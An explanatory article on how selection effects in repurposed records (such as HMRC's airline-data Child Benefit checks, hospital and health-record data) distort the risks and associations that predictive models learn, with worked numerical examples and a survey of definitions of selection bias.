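# Hidden selection effects when repurposed data trains high-stakes models

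## Data collected for one purpose, used to train a model for another

Repurposed data are records made for one purpose, such as treating patients, billing insurers or investigating fraud, and later used for another. Many of the models that hospitals, lenders, welfare agencies and courts rely on were trained on such data. The people who made the records had their own reasons for choosing whom to include, what to measure and which cases to follow to the end. A selection effect is the distortion that arises when the cases in the data differ systematically from the cases that matter for the new use. It is hidden when the data file doesn't show how the cases came to be included.

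A recent British case shows that the problem can arise even without a model. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who with some exceptions must live in the UK. Some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, compared HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger records and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. By October 2025 HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants and stopped their payments at once, leaving them to prove that they still lived in the UK. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

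The travel records were weak evidence of emigration, in large part because they were collected for another purpose. A Home Office (2020) guide to its border statistics describes a system that matches passenger details to visa records to check whether visa holders left before their visas expired. The published statistics covered only people whose nationality normally requires a visa, because the Home Office had more information on them and trusted the matching more. The guide also warned that the system could miss people leaving through the Common Travel Area, the free-movement zone that the UK shares with Ireland. Unlike the people in those statistics, many Child Benefit claimants are British citizens, who need no visa to come home.

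Airlines send passenger details ahead of the flight, so a person who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. The UK does not collect border-control data on exits, and its data on entries are not in the systems that the Home Office uses for sharing. HMRC's exercise used only flight data, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned, as did people who flew from Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry*, a news report, describes a self-employed lecturer on the Isle of Wight who lost her payments over a work trip to Mexico that had been cancelled more than a year earlier and for which she had never checked in.

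HMRC knew that the travel data alone could not establish residency. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked up each match in the payroll tax system and dropped claimants who had a continuing UK job. HMRC left this step out of the 2025 rollout because it was using temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them. That autumn it brought back a simpler version of the check, which cleared 5,327 people. But payroll records do not cover self-employed people, including the lecturer.

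HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave Parliament the newest figures in September. By late July 2026, about 14,400 of the claimants had turned out to be eligible and about 9,300 (39%) ineligible. In Northern Ireland, where the gap in the travel data was best documented, 744 of 826 (90%) were eligible.

This case involved data matching, not a trained model. A person wrote the rule (12 weeks away, according to flight records), and HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each decision to suspend. Training derives a model's rule from past cases, so the rule can contain the same kind of gap without anyone having written it down.

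### How a model learns from records, and how to read its scores

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) explains the process using a lender that wants to predict who will repay. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 people. Each record holds inputs, such as income, occupation and debts, and a label, the recorded outcome the model is to predict. Here the label is 1 if the person defaulted and 0 if they repaid. The developers might use 600 records for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model, and 300 for a final test.

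Training a model means searching for the settings that minimize a penalty. One common penalty, cross-entropy, is −log *p* for a prediction *p* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0. For any group of records with identical inputs, the average penalty is lowest when *p* equals the share of 1s in the group. If 30 of 100 such borrowers in the file defaulted, the prediction with the lowest average penalty is 0.30, even if the true default rate for similar people outside the file is 0.10.

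Deployment means using the finished model on new people or cases, which are called the target population. Suresh and Guttag point out that this population may not resemble the sample used to build the model, and that developers often take an existing dataset instead of collecting one. The 300 test records do not protect against a mismatch with the target population because they come from the same file as the other 700. Any kind of borrower missing from the training data is also missing from the test data.

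One of the two performance measures that recur in this literature is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, suppose a model scores five borrowers on their risk of default. The two who defaulted had scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and the three who repaid had scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means the model tends to score positive cases below negative ones.

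The other measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the frequencies that occur. Of the people to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% should default. The crudest check compares totals. The five predictions above add up to 1.9 defaults, close to the two that happened. If every prediction were divided by 100, the order would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the predictions would add up to only 0.019 defaults. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which had an AUROC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing its outputs by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would get an estimate below the 10% threshold that doctors often use for advanced surgery.

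Anyone computing either measure needs labels, and so can compute it only for people whose outcome somebody wrote down.

How much such errors matter depends on the use. A use is high-stakes when a model's output weighs heavily in a decision about someone's health, liberty, income or opportunities. Governments have similar categories. The White House budget office, OMB, requires US agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact AI". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, OPM, sets two tests for that category: whether the output serves as a principal basis for a decision, and whether the decision has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on a person's interests, such as access to a job. A human signature alone does not exempt a system, and OPM says the official has to review the supporting data and the reasoning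 independently. The European Union's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law of July 2026 postponed many of the obligations.

### One blood-pressure reading, from clinic to dataset

The path that repurposed data takes from collection to reuse is best described in medicine. Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018), in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use*, trace what has to happen before a fact about a patient reaches an analyst through the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file in which a clinic or hospital documents a patient's care. Their running example is a blood-pressure reading taken by a family doctor.

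For a reading to exist, someone must notice a reason to take it. That depends mostly on the doctor's judgement about the patient, but also on professional guidelines, how busy the practice is, and whether patients can go straight to a specialist, who would take the reading somewhere else.

Next, someone has to enter the information in a form that a computer can find again. Practices use different software, and studies have found that what doctors record differs considerably between brands. A hurried doctor may type a note in free text, which is hard to process later. Verheij et al. suggest that some doctors hesitate to record a patient's heavy drinking, or an uncertain diagnosis, if colleagues elsewhere will see it. Payment rules and the available diagnostic codes also influence what doctors record.

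Then a program must extract the entry from the practice's system. The software vendor usually writes that program and often keeps its workings secret, so later users can judge it only by its output. Some patients object to sharing their data, and some practices refuse. The central database must be able to store what arrives, even though practices may use different coding schemes. Finally, a data manager and a researcher cut a study file from the database. They drop variables, apply quality filters and perhaps link the file to another source, which leaves complete data only for people who appear in both. A reading can disappear at any of these points. Verheij and colleagues compare the sequence to a food chain, in which contamination at one stage carries through to all later ones.

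Their comparison of two countries shows how payment schemes can affect whose readings are recorded. They report that performance payments in the Netherlands reward family doctors for taking yearly readings from patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, whereas the payment scheme in the United Kingdom promoted a yearly reading for the whole population. British records would then hold readings for nearly everyone, while Dutch records would be complete only for the chronically ill.

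Suppose we compare 1,000 adults in Britain with 1,000 equally healthy adults in the Netherlands. In each group, 200 chronically ill people have an average systolic blood pressure (the upper number) of 145, and the other 800 average 125, so the true mean is 129. If British doctors measure everyone, their records average 129. If Dutch doctors measure all 200 of the ill but only 80 of the others, their records average (200 × 145 + 80 × 125) / 280, or about 139. Verheij and colleagues say that such a gap is not a failure of data quality, because it reflects a real difference in medical practice. The gap is also harder to catch because every reading is accurate, so a search for typing errors or impossible values would find nothing wrong with the Dutch records.

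They list 13 possible sources of bias along the chain, from reimbursement to the analyst's choice of method. The list comes from their own experience with these databases and from discussions during a European research project. They did not measure the effects, and they say the size and direction of most were "largely unknown". The list is a good checklist of places to look for bias, but it gives no estimate of how wrong a given dataset is.

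### The case for reusing records

Verheij and colleagues reject the conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. They prefer an older definition from the quality-control writer Joseph Juran, under which data are good if they are fit for their intended use. By this definition, the same dataset can be excellent for one question and useless for another.

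They also have good reasons for wanting the files. Routine records already exist, so studying them costs comparatively little, and they can cover very large numbers of people over many years. Surveys also have selection problems because some people refuse to answer, and those who do answer may misremember or say what sounds respectable. These problems affect health records less. Health records accumulate continuously, and a family doctor's records include the time before and after a hospital stay. They can also show how well a drug works in ordinary patients, which is often less well than in a trial. But a larger sample does not remove a systematic error. With a million Dutch patients instead of a thousand, the average in the example above would still be about 139, with a narrower margin of error.

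Even the Child Benefit exercise had some merit. HMRC's alternative was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. In the pilot, which included the payroll check, HMRC found ineligibility in 61% of enquiries, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, adding ferry and rail records and restoring the payroll check. According to Marks, almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible, but HMRC had opened almost 4,100 by then, so the final rate could be quite different.

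### Three questions to ask of any repurposed dataset

If someone did train a model on HMRC's case files to predict which claimants have emigrated, asking three questions would reveal most of what could go wrong. The same questions apply to hospital or bank records.

The first rollout searched only flights. A family that left for good by ferry would not have shown up as absent, so the case files would contain few such families for the model to learn from.

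The travel data recorded an intention to fly, which was used as a proxy for absence from the country. The outcome is also ambiguous. HMRC ended payments to people who did not answer its letters, so "ineligible" covers both proven emigrants and people who did not reply. The meaning of "eligible" changed partway through the data, because from late October 2025 HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence.

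Repurposed data may include outcomes for only some people, and which people can depend on when the data is collected. For the pilot, HMRC planned to send the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and 4,262 matches came back. The exercise did not establish whether the others were eligible. Among the people HMRC did investigate, the share found ineligible changed over time. By December 2025, HMRC had closed 13,800 cases from the first rollout, and only 8% of those were ineligible. By July 2026, with nearly all of the cases closed, the figure was 39%. Payroll checks and phone calls had cleared many eligible families quickly, while most findings of ineligibility came in the new year. A model trained in December on the closed cases would have learned an average risk about one-fifth of the eventual one.

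## When selection changes what a model learns

Ineligible claimants made up 8% of the Child Benefit cases HMRC had closed by December 2025, but 39% of those closed by the following July. If the July results are right, the December data included about 1,100 of the 9,300 ineligible claimants (12%) and about 12,700 of the 14,400 eligible ones (88%). Eligible claimants were therefore about seven times as likely as ineligible ones to be in the December data. That ratio is enough to reduce the ineligible share from 39% to 8%, and the formula for calculating this change covers most of the ways selection can mislead a model.

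### The selection identity

Let *x* stand for a case's inputs and *y* for its outcome, with *y* = 1 for a person who is sick, defaults or turns out to be ineligible, and *y* = 0 otherwise. The selection indicator S is 1 if the case is in the training data with a usable label, and 0 otherwise. A developer wants P(*y* | *x*), the chance of the outcome among everyone in the target population with inputs *x*. Training on the selected cases instead estimates P(*y* | *x*, S=1), the chance among those cases only.

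To connect them, take everyone with inputs *x* and ask what share both have outcome *y* and appear in the file. One way to get the answer is to start with the share who have outcome *y* and multiply by the fraction of those people whom the file includes: P(*y* | *x*) × P(S=1 | *x*, *y*). Another is to start with the share who are in the file and multiply by the fraction of those who have outcome *y*: P(S=1 | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, S=1). The two products are equal. Dividing both by P(S=1 | *x*) gives

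P(*y* | *x*, S=1) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(S=1 | *x*, *y*) / P(S=1 | *x*)

This is Bayes' rule, and it requires only that the file include some people with inputs *x*. The fraction at the end is the distortion. It equals 1 when people with outcome *y* enter the file at the same rate as everyone else with the same inputs.

For a yes/no outcome, odds are easier to work with. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Write the identity once for *y* = 1 and once for *y* = 0, divide the first by the second, and P(S=1 | *x*) cancels:

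odds in the training data = true odds × P(S=1 | *x*, Y=1) / P(S=1 | *x*, Y=0)

The last fraction, the recording ratio, is the probability that a positive case enters the data divided by the probability that a negative case with the same inputs does. For HMRC's December files as a whole, it was 0.12/0.88, or about 0.14. Multiplying the true odds of 0.64 (39 to 61) by this ratio gives odds of about 0.09, or a risk of 8%.

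*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* (Chung and Lin, 2023) uses the logarithm of this ratio. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes, adds up contributions from the inputs to get the log of the odds, so selection adds one more term to the sum. If that term is the same for everybody, it shifts all the predictions together, but if it varies with the inputs, the variation becomes part of the contributions the model estimates for them.

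### Four cases

Econometricians had studied this problem for decades, mostly because people choose whether to answer surveys. In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) restated the problem for machine learning and divided it into cases according to what the selection variable S depends on.

**Selection at random.** If S depends on neither the inputs nor the outcome, the recording ratio is 1 and the file is a random sample of the population. Selection then widens the estimates' margins of error but causes no other problem. As Zadrozny points out, standard learning methods assume this case, often implicitly.

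**Selection on the inputs only.** A clinic might see mostly old people but, at any given age, be equally likely to see the sick and the well. The recording ratio is again 1, so the risk at each age is the same inside and outside the file. Only the mix of ages differs, which is called covariate shift. A model flexible enough to learn a separate risk for each age will get those risks right wherever it has enough data.

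When selection leaves few records of some kinds of cases, a model too simple to fit the true pattern can predict those cases badly. Suppose the true risk of a disease is 5% at age 40, 10% at 60 and 35% at 80, and the model can only fit a straight line. If nearly all the records come from people aged 40 and 60, the line rises by 5 points every 20 years and predicts about 15% for an 80-year-old. A flexible model could learn the 35% from a modest number of 80-year-olds. If the file has no 80-year-olds, it fails positivity, the condition that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of selection. Any prediction at that age is then extrapolation, however flexible the model.

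Zadrozny tested several methods on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records. She made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample, drew 50 such samples at each of several sizes, and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. With logistic regression, the disadvantage of the biased samples shrank as they grew. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats the inputs as unrelated once the outcome is known, made more errors as the biased samples grew. Decision trees did very well, although her analysis had implied that selection would affect them, and she offered only a tentative explanation. The experiment covers one dataset, and its selection depended on a variable included in the models' inputs. Her theoretical result for logistic regression also assumes that the true risk has the logistic shape, and the straight line above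 violates that assumption.

For a real dataset to fall into this case, the developer has to give the model every variable that affected selection. In Zadrozny's example, a model that predicts a treatment's side effects should take as inputs everything doctors used to decide whom to treat, including any factors unrelated to side effects. She concedes that this may be impossible in practice but considers it a more realistic assumption than random selection. The assumption is often hard to meet with repurposed records, because much of what guided the doctor was never recorded.

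**Selection on the outcome only.** Suppose a disease registry includes 90% of sick people and 10% of well people, whatever their inputs. The recording ratio is then 9 for everyone. A true risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 50% in the file, and a true risk of 20% (1 to 4) becomes 69%. Those risks can't be used to decide whether someone passes a 30% threshold for treatment. But the ranking stays the same, because everyone's odds are multiplied by the same number. The sick people in the file are a fair sample of all sick people, and the well people are a fair sample of all well people, so any given model has the same AUROC in the file as in the population, apart from chance. In Chung and Lin's logistic model, this selection changes only the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk.

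This case is less common than it looks, because it requires sick people in every group to have the same chance of entering the file, including groups that live far from a hospital or avoid doctors.

When selection depends on both group and outcome, its effect depends on the recording ratio, which is the share of sick people recorded divided by the share of well people recorded. If this ratio differs between groups, the model learns a mixture of real differences in risk and differences in recording. If the ratios are far enough apart, the model's ranking of the groups by risk can reverse. If the ratios are equal, selection doesn't change the ranking. For example, a file might include 80% of the sick and 40% of the well in one group, and 40% and 20% in another, which gives a ratio of 2 in both.

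### How a file can reverse the order of two groups

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the true risk of a disease is 10% in A and 20% in B. The dataset includes 90% of the sick and 10% of the well from group A, and half of the sick and half of the well from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 200 |
| Well people | 900 | 800 |
| Sick people in the file | 90 | 100 |
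| Well people in the file | 90 | 400 |
| True risk | 10% | 20% |
| Risk in the file | 50% | 20% |

The odds form gives the same result. In A, multiplying the true odds of 1 to 9 by the recording ratio of 9 gives even odds. In B, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. B's true odds are 2.25 times A's, so the file reverses their order whenever A's recording ratio is more than 2.25 times B's. If the file had included 30% of the well people in A instead of 10%, A's ratio would have been 3 and its risk in the file would have been 25%, still above B's 20%.

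A held-out test would not reveal the error. On fresh records selected in the same way, predictions of 50% and 20% are perfectly calibrated, and the AUROC is 0.65 if we count ties as half. On all 2,000 people, the same predictions have an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A bigger file would not help either, because the shares would still be 50% and 20%. Someone who knew the four recording rates could correct the error by weighting each recorded person by one divided by their rate, but the file does not contain those rates.

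These numbers are invented, and the selection in them is severe. A milder case comes from Taiwan, where Chung and Lin had survey answers from 15,247 adults, about 88% of whom had agreed to let researchers link their answers to health insurance data. Researchers using the linked data would see only those who agreed, but Chung and Lin could compare them with the whole sample. Smokers' odds of having had a proctoscopy (an examination of the rectum) in the past year were 0.69 times those of nonsmokers in the whole sample and 0.76 times among those who agreed. Both figures show lower odds for smokers, and the difference between them is small, as one might expect when seven in eight people agreed. Many repurposed datasets include a much smaller share of the people they are meant to represent, which leaves more room for the recording ratio to vary.

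Selection can depend on an outcome that nobody knows yet. Suppose people in group A see a doctor only when they are in pain, and 90% of the sick and 10% of the well are in pain. In group B, half of the sick and half of the well come for routine check-ups. This produces exactly the records in the table, even though the clinic diagnosed nobody in advance.

If the file omits pain, the model learns a risk of 50% for all of group A. If the file includes it, the model learns that someone in group A *who is in pain* has a 50% risk. This is also true in the whole population, where 90 of the 180 people in pain are sick. But the file contains none of the 820 people in group A without pain, of whom 10 are sick, so the model has to extrapolate to a group whose true risk is about 1%. An unrecorded cause of the disease, such as smoking, can cause similar errors if it also affects who sees a doctor. When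 selection depends on both the inputs and the outcome, Zadrozny sees no hope of learning the correct relationship from the selected sample alone. Her solution is to obtain the variables that controlled selection, for unselected cases as well as selected ones.

### Colliders and Berkson's hospital patients

Selection can also make two unrelated things look related. This can happen when data are selected on a collider, a variable that two others both cause. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, give the example of heart disease, which both smoking and a genetic variant can cause. In their example, people in the general population who have the variant are as likely to smoke as people without it. Among heart patients, however, people without the variant are more likely to smoke than people with it, because something else must have caused their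 disease.

In the classic example, the statistician Joseph Berkson argued in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) that two diseases unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital inpatients, because each disease affects the chance of admission. He criticized the habit of treating a table of patient counts as if it came from a laboratory experiment. An experimenter forms the groups before observing the effects, whereas hospital patients arrive with their diseases already present.

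Suppose, using invented numbers, that among 10,000 people, 10% have diabetes and 10% have an inflamed gallbladder, independently, so 100 have both. The hospital admits 5% of people with neither condition, 25% of those with one and 40% of those with both. It will then have 265 inpatients with diabetes, 40 of whom (15%) have an inflamed gallbladder, and 630 without diabetes, 225 of whom (36%) have one. A model trained on these inpatients would predict a lower risk of an inflamed gallbladder for people with diabetes.

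The odds form shows where this comes from. With gallbladder disease as the outcome, the true odds are 1 to 9 for everyone. The recording ratio is 40/25, or 1.6, among people with diabetes and 25/5, or 5, among the rest. If the hospital had admitted only 10% of people with just one of the two diseases, the ratios would have been 4 and 2, and diabetes would have looked like a risk factor instead (31% against 18%). Something like this can happen in practice, since patients with several diseases at once tend to be over-represented in hospitals, according to *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge*, a guide for readers of medical research. So even when we know that selection acts through a collider, the direction of the error depends on the admission rates.

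The mistake has appeared in print. In the memoir *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls a well-known professor who concluded from autopsy data that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer, and vice versa. The statistician and a physician, Willem van der Linden, used a small numerical example to show that this pattern could arise even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living, because each raises the risk of death and only the dead have autopsies. The autopsy data therefore could not settle whether the diseases were related.

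### Errors that a complete file would not fix

Confounding, measurement error and change over time can produce equally wrong numbers. One way to tell them from selection effects is to imagine a file that includes everyone in the population the records came from, so that S = 1 for every case. Selection effects would disappear, but the other problems would remain.

Confounding arises when an exposure and an outcome share a cause. Hernán and colleagues give the example of people who carry matches, who get lung cancer more often than other people because smokers carry matches. A census of the whole population would show the association just as clearly. The association is not a problem for a predictive model, since people who carry matches really are at higher risk. It becomes a problem when someone uses the model to choose an intervention, such as confiscating matches to prevent lung cancer.

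Terminology makes the distinction harder to keep. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, report that other disciplines call confounding "selection into treatment", among other names. The distinction also makes no practical difference in some studies. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of exercise and heart disease among firefighters. Suppose a taste for physical activity makes people both exercise and join the fire service, while their parents' social position affects both whether they join and, through childhood diet, their risk of heart disease. Nothing here causes both exercise and heart disease, so there is no confounding in the general population. Among firefighters, however, exercise and heart disease become associated because joining is a collider. The remedy is to compare firefighters whose parents had similar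 social positions, as one would if the problem were confounding.

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true value. Closing every HMRC case would not have distinguished people who had emigrated from people who had only failed to answer a letter.

Change over time means that, by the time the model is used, the inputs no longer relate to the outcome as they did when the records were made. Even a complete archive of HMRC cases from before HMRC accepted confirmation by telephone would misrepresent later results, because the same family could now get a different result.

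### What epidemiologists mean by "selection bias"

Researchers disagree about which of these distortions the term "selection bias" covers. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2020) describes the traditional definition in epidemiology as a systematic difference between the association in the people studied and the association in the people eligible for the study. One problem with this definition is that whether selection counts as bias can depend on how the association is measured. For example, selection on the outcome can change the risk ratio without changing the odds ratio.

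Hernán and colleagues proposed defining selection bias by its causal structure, as the bias that comes from conditioning on a common effect of two causes. Conditioning means restricting or adjusting an analysis by that common effect, called a collider, or by something the collider causes. One of the two causes must be the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other must be the outcome or a cause of the outcome. The definition covers Berkson's inpatients, studies of volunteers, and studies that lose track of some participants. Hernán and colleagues said they did not aim to set rules about terminology, but later work has treated their proposal as one of the main definitions.

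Selection can also distort an estimate without a collider. Suppose a chemical raises the risk of a disease by 10 percentage points in people over 65 and by 2 points in younger people. In a population split evenly between the two groups, the average effect is 6 points. A file in which 90% of people are over 65 will give 9.2 points, because it has too many of the people in whom the effect is large. This happens even if exposure to the chemical has nothing to do with age or with who is in the file. Kenah traces the point to a 1977 paper by Sander Greenland, in which losing participants distorted a risk ratio although the losses were unrelated to the exposure.

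*Toward a Clearer Definition of Selection Bias When Estimating Causal Effects* (Lu et al., 2022) therefore widens the term to cover any departure from the true causal effect in the original population that results from selecting the sample. Type 1 selection bias comes from restricting the sample to some level of a collider, and type 2 comes from restricting it on a variable that changes the size of the effect, such as age in the chemical example.

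Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, find that Lu and colleagues' informal rules for spotting each type of selection bias in a causal diagram seem to give wrong answers for some structures. They also point out that "the effect in the selected sample" is ambiguous when the treatment itself alters who is in the sample. In their example, a company studies whether flexible hours reduce sick leave among its current employees. If flexible hours also persuade people with chronic illnesses to stay, the current employees are a different group depending on whether the company adopts the policy.

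Selection bias is also still used in its older sense. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions*, a 2025 guide to research with health records, defines it as a sample that does not represent the target population. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a 2025 primer for stroke researchers, defines it as conditioning on a common effect. Data from a clinic that sees mostly old people, but sees the sick and the well at equal rates, has selection bias by the first definition and may have none by the second.

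Kenah's own definition is the closest to the four cases above. He says that, once confounding is dealt with, there is no selection bias if at least one of two conditions holds among people with the same measured characteristics: selection is unrelated to the outcome given the exposure, or selection is unrelated to the exposure given the outcome. If we replace the exposure with the model's inputs, the first condition is selection on the inputs only, and the second is selection on the outcome only. He notes that the first is more useful because it preserves the risks themselves. The second preserves only how common the exposure is among the sick and among the well, which is enough to estimate an odds ratio but not a risk, unless we have outside information.

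An odds ratio may be enough for someone estimating the effect of an exposure, but a doctor who wants to know whether a patient's risk is above 10% needs the risk itself. A dataset can therefore be free of selection bias by a careful epidemiological definition and still lead a model to predict risks several times too high. Conversely, Lu and colleagues' type 2 bias would distort an estimate of the chemical's average effect, but a flexible model with age and exposure among its inputs would still predict correctly for both old and young people. For a predictive model, it is more useful to ask whether the recording ratio differs from 1, whether it varies with the inputs, and whether some kinds of case are missing altogether.

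### Does a predictor need to care?

A developer might object that this problem matters only to people who study causes. Zadrozny herself wrote that classifier learning is mostly about predictive performance and not about "the underlying mechanisms that generate the data". If diabetic inpatients have less gallbladder disease than other inpatients, a model that uses that fact will predict better, whether or not the association exists outside the hospital.

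The objection is correct when deployment repeats the selection that produced the training data. Suppose the clinic in the A/B example uses its model only on people who come in for the same reasons as before, pain in group A and check-ups in group B. Half of the group A patients who come in are sick, so the model's 50% is correct for them. The target population is then the selected population, and P(*y* | *x*, S=1) is the probability the clinic needs.

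Suppose a health authority uses the same model to decide which 1,000 of the 2,000 people to invite for screening. The model ranks group A first, and screening all of A finds 100 sick people. Choosing 1,000 people at random would find about 150, and inviting group B would find 200. The model and the disease are the same as before, but the authority is applying the model to people who never had a reason to see a doctor. A second clinic, where people in group A come for check-ups too, would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

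Some datasets are selected in a way that no deployment could repeat. HMRC's December files included only cases that had already closed, and eligible families' cases closed sooner. A model meant to help staff when an enquiry opens would have to score every new claimant, because nobody knows then which cases will close quickly. In other datasets, the selection matches deployment at first, but using the model can end the match. Once the first clinic begins using its scores to decide whom to call in, people from group A without pain will start to arrive, and the 50% figure will no longer be right for the group A patients it sees.

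So a developer has to know why some people were recorded and others weren't, even though they can ignore what causes the disease. The training file alone doesn't show how people were selected. In the A/B example, the file would look the same if the true risks were 50% and 20% and the clinic had recorded people at random within each group.

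## Who is in the records

People have health records only if they have used health care, which takes both a reason to seek it and the means to get it. The reason is usually illness, and the means depend on money, transport and distance. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Healthcare utilization is a collider* that anyone working with health records studies only people who share one value of a collider (a variable affected by two or more others), even before applying any filters.

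One of their examples is the link between poverty and gout, a painful joint disease. Poverty may raise the risk of gout, and it also makes care harder to get. They say that health records will exaggerate the link, which is right if poverty keeps a larger share of people without gout out of the records than of people with it. Suppose the records include 90% of richer people with gout and 60% of those without it, but only 60% and 20% of poorer people. People with gout are then 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as people without it among the rich, and 3 times as likely among the poor, so poverty would appear to double the odds of gout even if it had no effect.

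### Two unrelated diseases in one clinic

In Weiskopf and colleagues' main example, a class of medical students wants to know whether gout is related to rheumatoid arthritis (RA), another joint disease. The example assumes the two are unrelated, though researchers debate this. Half the students read the charts of 10,000 randomly chosen patients and find a risk ratio of 1.0, meaning that RA is equally common in people with and without gout. The others try to save time by reading only the charts of the 1,427 who attended the rheumatology clinic. They find a risk ratio of 0.11, as if gout protected people against RA.

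The counts below are invented, but they reproduce both totals and both risk ratios. In this example, the clinic sees everyone with either disease and about a tenth of the other patients.

| | All patients | Clinic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gout and RA | 4 | 4 |
| Gout only | 396 | 396 |
| RA only | 96 | 96 |
| Neither | 9,504 | 931 |
| Risk of RA with gout | 1% | 1% |
| Risk of RA without gout | 1% | 9.3% |
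| Risk ratio | 1.0 | 0.11 |

In this version, the clinic's charts give the right risk of RA for people with gout but overstate it for people without gout, because the clinic sees few of the people who have neither disease. A model trained on these charts would predict a 9% risk of RA for anyone without gout, about nine times too high for the 10,000 patients as a whole.

The students could have made much the same mistake without choosing patients by clinic. Suppose they had counted a case of gout only if the chart held a result from joint aspiration, in which a doctor draws fluid from the joint with a needle. Rheumatologists do this more often than family doctors, so the rule would mostly select people who had been to the clinic. The test result is a descendant of the collider, meaning that the collider helps to cause it, and selecting on it has a similar effect. Even requiring a diagnosis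 code can do this, since specialists are more likely to record the diagnosis properly.

### Requiring enough data

Developers often drop patients whose records contain too little data to use. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014) mention a study in which only 59.7% of 122,270 otherwise eligible patients had sufficient data. To find out which patients are favoured by requiring sufficient data, they took 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at a New York medical center or two affiliated hospitals and counted the days in the previous year on which each had a laboratory result or a medication order.

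The researchers measured illness by the rating that anaesthetists give each patient, partly from direct examination, because it didn't depend on how full the record was. Class 1 is a healthy person and class 4 is someone whose disease is a constant threat to life. They left out the two rarer classes above that. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and other factors, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders. A quarter of the sample had no laboratory results, so a rule requiring even one would have excluded them.

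Some patients had full records for reasons other than severe illness. Patients aged 21 to 30 averaged 5.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 3.7 days for those aged 61 to 70. Pregnancy probably explains the difference, since nearly a fifth of the sample had a diagnosis related to pregnancy or childbirth, and these patients averaged 6.3 days. At these hospitals, a rule requiring a minimum amount of data would therefore favour both the gravely ill and women who had recently been pregnant. Rusanov and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered records, so their study doesn't measure how much this over-representation would worsen a model's predictions.

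### Diabetes and torn shoulders

Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, tested the effect of such a filter in real records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They examined whether diabetes and obesity are associated with tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder, by comparing people with tears (cases) to people without them (controls).

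Requiring controls to have a scan showing an intact shoulder excludes people with undiscovered tears. But doctors order shoulder scans for people with shoulder trouble, so someone whose scan shows no tear probably has another problem. Several of these problems, such as frozen shoulder, are associated with diabetes. Ueland and colleagues therefore ran the comparison with and without the scan requirement. Among controls who were not required to have a scan, 7% had a previous shoulder injury and 1% had type 1 diabetes. Among controls with scans, the figures were 54% and 4%. About 3% of the cases had type 1 diabetes in either design.

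Without the scan requirement, type 1 diabetes was associated with roughly double the odds of a shoulder tear (odds ratios of 2.19 and 2.09, depending on how cases were identified). With it, the odds ratio was 0.92, which is compatible with no association. Further restricting the data to people with a recorded body mass index lowered the odds ratio to about 0.75, and also requiring genetic data lowered it to 0.60. Someone who saw only the last two results could conclude that diabetes protects against shoulder tears.

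The controls without scans are also an imperfect standard. They averaged 11 days of contact with the medical center, compared with 42 for the cases identified from diagnosis and procedure codes, so doctors had fewer chances to record any diabetes they had. Still, their rate of type 1 diabetes was close to the national rate, while the rate in the scanned controls was several times higher.

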